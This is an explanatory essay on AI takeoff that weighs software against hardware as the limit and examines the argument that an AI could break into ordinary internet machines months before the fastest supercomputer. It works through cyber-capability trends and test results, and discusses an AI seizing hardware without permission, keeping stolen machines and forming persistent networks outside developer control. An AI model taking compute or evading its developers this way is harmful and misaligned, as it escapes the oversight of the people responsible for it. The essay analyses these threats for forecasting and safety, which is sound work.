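# Software or hardware as the limit on early AI takeoff, and the timing of milestones under smooth progress

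## What do software, hardware and takeoff mean here?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, and much of the disagreement is about what would set its pace. An AI system needs software (algorithms, training data and code) and hardware (chips, and the memory, networks and electricity they need to run). Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress could depend mainly on how quickly they find better software or on how many chips they can get. One argument that software would be the limit is that an AI could exploit the internet months before it could exploit the fastest supercomputer, so hardware would not hold it back.

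In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count better algorithms, data, training exercises and research management as software improvements. They point out that a developer can put a better AI system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and data centres.

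### Training, experiments and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers (the weights) and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random. In pretraining, a program has the network predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of tokens. In post-training, the model might, for instance, attempt mathematics or programming problems while a program checks its attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

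All of this takes compute, or computing power. Researchers measure it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or as a rate (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H800, a chip common in Chinese data centres, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. Training runs reach only part of that rate because chips sit idle while data moves between them. At a quarter of its peak rate, one H800 performs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

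A developer uses compute in three ways. Training compute builds the finished model. Experiment compute tests research ideas beforehand, in trial runs of various sizes, many on models that are never released. Inference compute runs the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff.

Final training runs take up a small part of what AI developers spend on research and development compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they tend to use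 chips less efficiently than final runs do.

A developer can run short of compute for one purpose while it has plenty for another. A large training run needs thousands of chips working in step for months. With too little compute for experiments, researchers have to wait to test good ideas. With too little for inference, the developer can run fewer copies of the model, or has to run them more slowly. The amounts of compute used for different purposes can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain and Wu's figures, thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more.

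Inference compute looks plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than present models, which may well be wrong for the first one. But even a figure a hundred times lower would far exceed the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. All of these AI researchers would have to share the same stock of experiment compute.

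### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Counting chips misses improvements in software. The usual measure of these improvements is algorithmic progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model once needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a certain test score, and a newer method reaches the same score with 10^24 FLOP, algorithmic progress over that period is threefold.

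Suppose the developer has also doubled its hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it has grown by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. The developer can now train a model that would have taken six times its original hardware under the old method. We can add the doublings from each factor because the factors multiply, which gives about 2.6 doublings in total, 1.6 from software and 1 from hardware. Software therefore accounts for about 60% of the progress in this example.

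Multiplying the hardware and software gains is a simplification. Some methods save a great deal of compute in large training runs and very little in small ones, so the software gain partly depends on having the hardware. Training and inference efficiency also have different effects. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, while more efficient training lets them produce a more capable one. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how many extra researchers a gain in training efficiency is equivalent to, but most takeoff forecasts have to assume an answer.

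### Fast and smooth at the same time

Takeoff speed is measured by the calendar time between two specified levels of ability. Progress is smooth if a chosen measure grows at a steady or slowly changing proportional rate, without jumps, so a measure that doubles every week can be as smooth as one that doubles every decade.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a takeoff that is both fast and smooth. AI systems start by doing a small part of the world's mental work, and do more of it as they become cheaper. Economic growth speeds up gradually until output doubles in between a month and a year, a range Yudkowsky takes from the economist Robin Hanson. (World output has recently taken about fifteen years to double.) Yudkowsky defends a more abrupt scenario, the "hard takeoff", in which one system greatly improves itself before anyone has built a new chip factory,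 either by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware on existing servers. A takeoff can also be slow but include a jump. For example, a laboratory might discover a method that lifts AI past most experts overnight, then need ten years to find another like it.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the measure. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a time horizon of about four minutes for the company's best model in March 2024 and 12 hours for its successor two years later, a doubling every three to four months. Progress looks fairly smooth by this measure. But an employer who had only eight-hour tasks would have found the models of little use for most of those two years, and then very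 useful.

### What "binding constraint" means

The binding constraint on a particular milestone, such as an AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, is the input that would bring the milestone forward the most if it were increased slightly. To compare inputs, we increase each one in turn by the same small percentage, keep the others fixed, and work out how much sooner the milestone would arrive. This is a better test than picking the input that costs the most or is hardest to buy, as people often do. If 10% more chips would save two months and a 10% gain in software efficiency would save three weeks, hardware is the binding constraint, however much the company spends on programmers.

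The factor that limits progress can change as work proceeds. Suppose programming takes up half the time of a research project, and AI makes programming ten times faster. The project now needs 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of its original time, so it runs about 1.8 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the pace, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, as Anthropic's AI system, Claude, wrote more and more of the company's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

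Anthropic expects the main constraint on AI development to keep changing. If AI systems could design their own successors without human help, the pace of development would depend on the supply of compute, or on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. Anthropic also says that chip fabrication, electricity grids or the connections between chips might slow progress before then. Whether software or hardware limits takeoff therefore depends on the stage of development.

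### From Good to the present dispute

The idea of a takeoff dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would not take long to surpass human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists his remark among the early statements of the idea. The classic version is by the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

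Good did not say whether the improvement would come from software or hardware, though he showed some faith in hardware. He thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron.

Later writers relied much more on hardware. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1985 that faster computers would speed up the AI systems that design computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. A speed explosion requires the AI designers to become faster, but not more intelligent. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years of design work. Once AI does the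 designing, each doubling also doubles the designers' speed, so the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He began with the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030, and he expected intelligent machines to follow because AI had advanced when its researchers got faster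 computers. From 1960 to 1990, most of them had worked with machines that ran about a million instructions a second, which he thought explained three decades of disappointment.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) condensed this "hardware argument" into two premises. The first is that processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades. The second is that once it is cheap, the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two more decades. If both premises hold, human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

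Critics disputed the step from cheap hardware to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) observed that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not brought anything close to an equal increase in machine intelligence. Chalmers held that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. If so, hardware might keep improving long after it was good enough, and a late breakthrough in software would create a hardware overhang, in which a new AI could immediately use existing machines beyond those it needs to run.

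Later developments have supported the hardware argument more than its critics expected, but they have not settled the matter. The peak rate of a single H800 is about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, although the comparison is loose because the chip's operations are simpler than the instructions he had in mind. Denain and Wu assume that such a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Creating a mind took more than one rented chip, since developers first had to train models on very large clusters. Moravec partly foresaw this split between training and running. He pictured factory supercomputers that would train robots and cheaper machines that would run copies of the result.

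Recent work has turned to software because AI systems now produce so much of it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that by August, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. Humans still choose most of the research directions. It is not yet clear whether this can grow into a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone with hardware held fixed. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it.

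In practice, however, hardware isn't fixed. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. With software and hardware both growing this fast, we can't tell from the overall pace of progress which one limits it.

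## Why would an AI be able to exploit the internet months before the fastest supercomputer?

Ordinary computers are easier to break into than a supercomputer, and there are a great many of them, so an AI could get all the hardware it needed over the internet months before it could get into the fastest supercomputer. This argument is a reply to some older writing on takeoff, in which an AI starts on a modest computer and then moves to the fastest supercomputer in the world. If takeoff had to wait for that move, hardware would determine when it happened.

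### Why the supercomputer mattered

*Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016) compares two computers to explain why we might expect a fast takeoff. AlphaGo used about 0.5 petaflops (0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) when it beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016. The world's fastest supercomputer at the time, China's TaihuLight, could run at almost 100 petaflops, about 200 times as much. Alexander asks what would happen if Google developed a human-level AI on a system like AlphaGo's and the Chinese government then moved it to TaihuLight.

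Extra computing power might make the AI more intelligent. Brain size correlates with intelligence, both across species and among people, and Alexander takes this as a sign that more computing power would help an AI too. He doesn't know how much it would help, but suggests that an AI with an IQ of 100 might reach 200 or 300. Even if the AI became no more intelligent, it would think 200 times as fast. An AI that made one discovery on the scale of Einstein's every five years would then make one about every nine days.

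The larger machine already exists, so the AI gets faster or cleverer as soon as its program is copied there, without any improvement to the software. This 200-fold hardware overhang made access to the top machine look like the event that would start a takeoff.

In Alexander's example, the owners of the supercomputer move the AI onto it themselves. The internet argument is about an AI that takes hardware without permission, whether on its own initiative or because somebody told it to.

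### The argument in five steps

The argument has no standard published version, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Most machines on the internet have weak defences, and the fastest supercomputer has strong ones.
2. The skill of AI systems at breaking into computers rises smoothly.
3. AI systems will therefore be able to break into many internet machines some time before they can break into the supercomputer.
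4. The machines on the internet already add up to more hardware than a new AI needs.
5. An AI's skill, and not a shortage of hardware, therefore decides when takeoff can begin.

There is good evidence that many machines have weak defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The victims had mostly neglected basic security measures. An attacker on the internet can also choose its targets. An AI that can break into one machine in a thousand could still get into an enormous number of them, but with the same odds against a single supercomputer it would almost certainly fail.

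It is harder to say how well guarded the fastest supercomputer is. Its owners have a lot to lose and can afford security staff, but many supercomputers serve large numbers of outside scientists, and every extra user makes a machine harder to protect. The argument only requires that the two kinds of target differ in how hard they are to exploit, and it would be odd if they didn't.

### Getting in and making use

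Here, "exploiting" a computer can mean gaining access to it or getting useful work out of it. The argument requires both, because an AI gains nothing from access to a million machines it cannot run on, or from knowing how to use a supercomputer it cannot access.

Which target an AI could exploit first may depend on whether "exploit" means getting in or using the hardware well. The internet is probably easier to get into, but a supercomputer is easier to use well, because its chips sit in one place with fast connections between them. An AI on the internet would have to divide its work among scattered machines of different kinds, many with too little memory to hold a large model.

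Suppose an AI can break into large numbers of internet machines in January and into the supercomputer in September. It could run on the supercomputer immediately, but it doesn't learn to spread its work across the internet until the following January. Exploiting either target requires both access and the ability to run on it, so the AI exploits the supercomputer in September and the internet four months later, even though it could break into the internet machines first.

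A defender of the argument could answer that spreading work across many machines also takes skill, so software would be the limit either way. This answer works if better programming can solve the problem, but not if the connections between the machines are too slow, which is a hardware limit. How much usable computing power the internet contains is therefore a separate question from how easily an AI could break into it.

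### How long the gap would be

An AI would be able to exploit the internet before the fastest supercomputer, but whether the gap is months depends on how much harder the supercomputer is to break into and how fast the AI's skill is growing.

Let skill grow at a steady proportional rate g, so that after t months it has gone from S₀ to S₀ × e^(gt). Call the skill needed for the easier target E and the skill needed for the harder one H. An AI reaches E after ln(E/S₀)/g months, and H after ln(H/S₀)/g months. Subtracting one from the other gives

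gap = ln(H/E) / g

The starting level S₀ cancels out, so we can calculate the delay between AI systems being able to exploit the easier target and the harder one without knowing how skilled these systems are now.

Time horizons offer a way to put numbers into the formula. Suppose the harder target needs skill on tasks four times as long, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Two doublings separate the targets, so the gap is eight months. (In the formula, g is ln 2 divided by 4, or about 0.173 a month, and ln 4 divided by 0.173 is 8.)

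Several groups have measured how fast this skill grows. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates the length of security task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. For software engineering tasks, the institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, whose tests included ten security professionals, estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

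The table shows the gap in months that each estimate implies if the harder target requires skill at tasks 2, 4 or 16 times as long.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
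| METR, software tasks | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

A gap of months is plausible, but smooth progress does not guarantee it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the gap stays under a year only if exploiting the supercomputer requires tasks less than about six times as long as those required to exploit the internet. If the tasks were a hundred times as long, the gap would be more than two and a half years. The ratio for a real supercomputer is unknown. Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and can easily complete some that people find hard.

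Skill may well be growing faster than these estimates suggest, which would shorten the gap. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either of the institute's trends predicted. The institute could not say whether these results marked a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

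Better defences would have the opposite effect, at least if the owners of the harder target are the ones who improve them. AI helps people find and fix weaknesses as well as exploit them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

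If the skill needed for the harder target grows at a rate h, the gap becomes ln(H/E)/(g − h), where H is the level needed when AI reaches the easier target. In the earlier example, if the supercomputer's defences improve fast enough to double the required task length every 12 months, the AI gains on them by one doubling every six months, and the gap grows from eight months to a year. If the defences improve as fast as the AI does, the AI never breaks into the supercomputer. But if most of the fixes go to ordinary machines, the AI takes longer to break into the easier target, and the gap narrows.

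### A test on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute's tests also give a rough indication of the order in which AI could compromise targets. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to take them over from start to finish.

One of the easier ranges, The Last Ones, is a small network with weak defences. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. Early in 2026, models were still some way from this level. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without custom tools, succeeded on a minority of a different set of simulated networks.

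Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

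The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike in earlier test networks, its builders did not plant a weak route into it. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

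The models' release dates are a better measure of the gap between the two networks than the dates of the reports. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), just under five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The reports are almost eight months apart, from April to December, but that overstates the gap because the institute spent five months designing and building Zero Energy. No model could have beaten it in the spring, and the two Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. Even five months may be too long, because the institute has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, and one of them might have solved it sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and failed, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

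We can also use the formula to estimate the difference in difficulty from the time gap. If the gap was 4.9 months and skill was doubling every 4.7 months, Zero Energy required skill on tasks about twice as long as those required for The Last Ones. If skill was really doubling every two months by then, the ratio was more than five. The institute calls Zero Energy significantly harder but can't put a number on the difference, so we don't know which ratio is closer.

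In the test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security staff to watch for intruders and respond to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the institute's setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, although they still had no login details.

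Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, since the purpose was to find out what the models can do, but the other conditions matter more. A supercomputer centre would have staff who could notice an intruder and shut it out, which neither range tested. Both ranges also started the models at least partly inside the network, so the results compare how hard two networks are to take over from within. They give little evidence of how hard the networks are to enter from outside, which may be where a supercomputer differs most from an ordinary machine. Still, the institute thinks the results understate what the models can do, and describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling".

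Irregular, a security company, has also tested how performance varies with difficulty, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's success rate as 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and zero on "elite" ones. The failure at the elite level fits the argument. But the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved about the same share of all three lower levels (14%, 15% and 17%). Human ratings of difficulty only roughly match what is difficult for an AI, so step 3 is safest when the targets differ greatly in difficulty.

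In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

### Would the AI keep its access?

An AI that breaks into a computer can lose access to it, because the owner can notice the intruder, disconnect the machine and repair the weakness. An AI that needs the hardware for weeks would have to stay hidden that long, and running a large model is heavy, constant work that people tend to notice.

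One reply is that the AI could keep replacing the machines it loses. If it gains 10,000 machines a day and keeps each for ten days on average, it will have about 100,000 at any time. A stolen supercomputer would be much less secure, because its one owner could take back the whole machine at once. The risk of detection therefore gives an AI another reason to prefer the internet.

The reply assumes that owners discover the intruder one at a time. But a software company can send the same fix to millions of machines, and the AI could lose most of them in a day. It would then need a new weakness, and the number of easy ones shrinks as weaker AI systems find them and companies fix them. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their developers' control that would be hard to contain. That is possible, but the tests on simulated networks don't show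 how likely it is, because nobody was trying to remove the models.

How much it matters to lose machines depends on what the AI uses them for. A final training run can take three months or more, and losing machines throughout would be a serious problem. Losing a machine matters less when the AI is running many separate copies of a finished model, because the others can keep running.

### Does the AI's skill depend on hardware?

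An AI's skill at breaking into computers depends partly on how much hardware it has, though the argument treats the two as separate. The AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. An AI with more inference compute could therefore reach the skill needed for a given target sooner, with no change to its software. More training compute could also raise the growth rate g in the formula.

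Even if an AI's skill determines when it can break into the internet, hardware could still be the limit on early takeoff. We can't tell whether hardware is the limit just from the order in which the AI can exploit the internet and the fastest supercomputer.

Attacking the networks that the institute has tested takes little hardware. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. At these prices, a shortage of inference compute would not limit an individual attack. These costs exclude the far larger amount of compute that OpenAI used to develop the models.

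### Developers already have the largest machines

Alexander's example depends on a human-level AI appearing on a small computer. A comment in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, questions this. If a human-level AI project used very little hardware, its developers could cheaply buy much more. But if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for worse software, it would be surprising if they weren't already using a lot of it.

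According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The old comparison between TaihuLight and AlphaGo now looks dated. TaihuLight's 100 petaflops is about the peak rate of a hundred H800 chips, which together would rent for $150 to $300 an hour. The match is loose because the chip's figure is for less precise arithmetic. AlphaGo's 0.5 petaflops is about half the peak rate of one chip.

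An AI system today starts out on some of the world's largest clusters, with its developer's permission, and would reach the rest of the internet afterwards, if at all. This is the reverse of the order the argument assumes. A defender could narrow the claim to other people's machines. An AI would probably still find it easier to take over many ordinary computers than a rival company's best cluster, so steps 1 to 3 still hold in that form.

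Step 5 is more doubtful. In Alexander's example, moving to a new machine multiplied the AI's hardware by 200. Suppose instead that a developer's own cluster supplies 90% of the computing power its AI could ever reach, and the rest of the internet supplies the other 10%. Taking over all those machines would increase the AI's hardware by only about 11%. Even an AI that was extremely good at breaking into computers could still have to wait for someone to make more chips.

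## How much computing power could an AI use on the internet, in large clusters and from new chips?

At the end of 2025, the AI chips running in data centres had roughly 30 times the computing power of the largest single data centre, but a model doesn't run or train equally well on all of those chips.

### Four sources of hardware

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips companies have sold, counts chips in H100 equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate by that of an Nvidia H100, which can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (The H800's 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, which take about twice the work.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

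| Source of hardware | End of 2025 (million H100s) | End of 2026 (million H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centre | 0.47 | 1.11 (November) |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 | about 7 (projection) |
| AI chips running in all data centres | 12 to 16 | 36 to 48 (projection) |
| Consumer devices online | unknown | unknown |

The projections assume that OpenAI's computing power will quadruple again in 2026 and that the world's will triple again. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives those rates for 2025 and predicts similar ones for 2026.

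The largest data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is close behind with 1.02 million. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements, then calculates how much computing the owner's usual chips could do with that power. It expects its figures for the record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time. The owner may also divide a data centre among several jobs, so it isn't always a single cluster.

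Forecasts for individual sites are less reliable. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's forecast that Meta's Prometheus site would draw more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites did not include Prometheus, although the fifth had just 473 megawatts. Either construction fell behind or Epoch AI now measures the site differently.

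OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a total power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s (90% range), assuming a likely mix of Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind may have had about as much compute. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development and the rest to run models for its users.

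The world total comes from chip companies' revenues, chip prices and analysts' estimates. Companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. With a three-month delay between sale and use, the equivalent of 16 million H100s would have been running by then, and with a six-month delay, 12 million.

Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for consumer devices, and Epoch AI doesn't count gaming chips. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. About 1,200 H100s have the same peak rate. But protein simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, so the same devices could have done more AI work. The figure also covers only the machines that people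 volunteered.

If an AI could use 100 million home computers, each a fiftieth as fast as an H100, they would in theory equal 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The number of computers and their speed are both guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Why the totals mislead

The H100 equivalent measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from its memory, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls counting operations "only half the story". The choice of measure can greatly change estimates of growth. The November 2026 listing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives one-year growth of 4.6 times for the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, but only 2.6 times for its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic.

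The amount of memory in each device also matters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding the model takes at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 28 high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Training takes several times more memory, because the chips also have to store the changes they are making to the weights.

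Splitting a model across home computers makes each copy of it slow. To produce a token, the first machine does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the second, and so on down the chain. If each step between 28 machines takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 1.4 seconds. At that speed, the 500,000 tokens an AI might produce in one researcher's working day would take eight days. Total output need not fall much, though, because an AI could send many pieces of work down the same chain at once.

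This problem doesn't arise when one machine, or a few in the same building, can hold the whole model. Different copies don't need to share their calculations, and a thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes. An AI could therefore run many copies of itself in scattered data centres with ordinary internet connections.

Training a large model is much harder to spread out. In the usual method, each group of chips takes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes and all update the model before starting the next batch. Internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis Research, which develops ways to train models over the internet. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending one set of changes for DeepSeek-V3 back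 and forth would take about eight days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that communication for all of the model's some 235,000 training rounds would take around 5,000 years.

Home computers also differ in speed, and their owners switch them off. A training program has to give slower machines less work and keep running when some go offline. Epoch AI thinks that good engineering can solve these problems and that slow connections are the more serious obstacle.

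Chips can spend too long waiting for data even inside a well-connected data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology it examined, an efficient three-month run can use at most about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Colossus 2, working at 30% of its peak rate, could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, a quarter of that limit. So a cluster several times as large might not train a model several times as fast unless its connections also improved.

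### Training over the internet

Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 rounds before the groups combine their changes. That cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of performance, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. Every participant would still need enough memory for the whole model, which rules out nearly all home computers.

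Other methods split the model itself between participants, so that none has to hold all of it. This suits large models better than small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines have to pass on but quadruples the arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on a volunteer network.

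DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more groups take part. Going from one group to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If efficiency keeps falling at the same rate, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond eight groups, so the real figure might be higher or lower.

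The three largest pretraining runs over the internet that Epoch AI found by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for a leading model such as Grok 4. They produced models with 8, 10 and 40 billion weights. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-weight model, was trained on a trillion tokens. Its machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes, or roughly 16% of their time, exchanging results. The finished model was about as capable as one that Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of compute, which suggests that the method did little harm at this scale.

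In December 2025, the Templar network was still training a larger model, with 72 billion weights. The network was achieving 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as 1,500 H100s running at 30% of their peak rate. The largest data centres could achieve more than 300 times as much.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, is easier to spread across scattered machines. Most of them only need to run the model and send back its attempts, and their copy of the model can be a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a model with 32 billion weights this way. The machines generating attempts supplied four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so an AI on the internet could do much of this work on scattered hardware.

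The compute used in training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that this decade, because the projects would struggle to find enough computers. It estimates that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the size of Folding@home and the money invested in Bitcoin's network. This limit might not apply to an AI that took machines without permission, since it wouldn't have to find volunteers or pay anyone, but it would have the same slow connections.

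AI companies can link their own data centres much more easily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would need fast fibre-optic links between them, which an AI that took over scattered machines wouldn't have.

### How many months sooner would a larger pool be enough?

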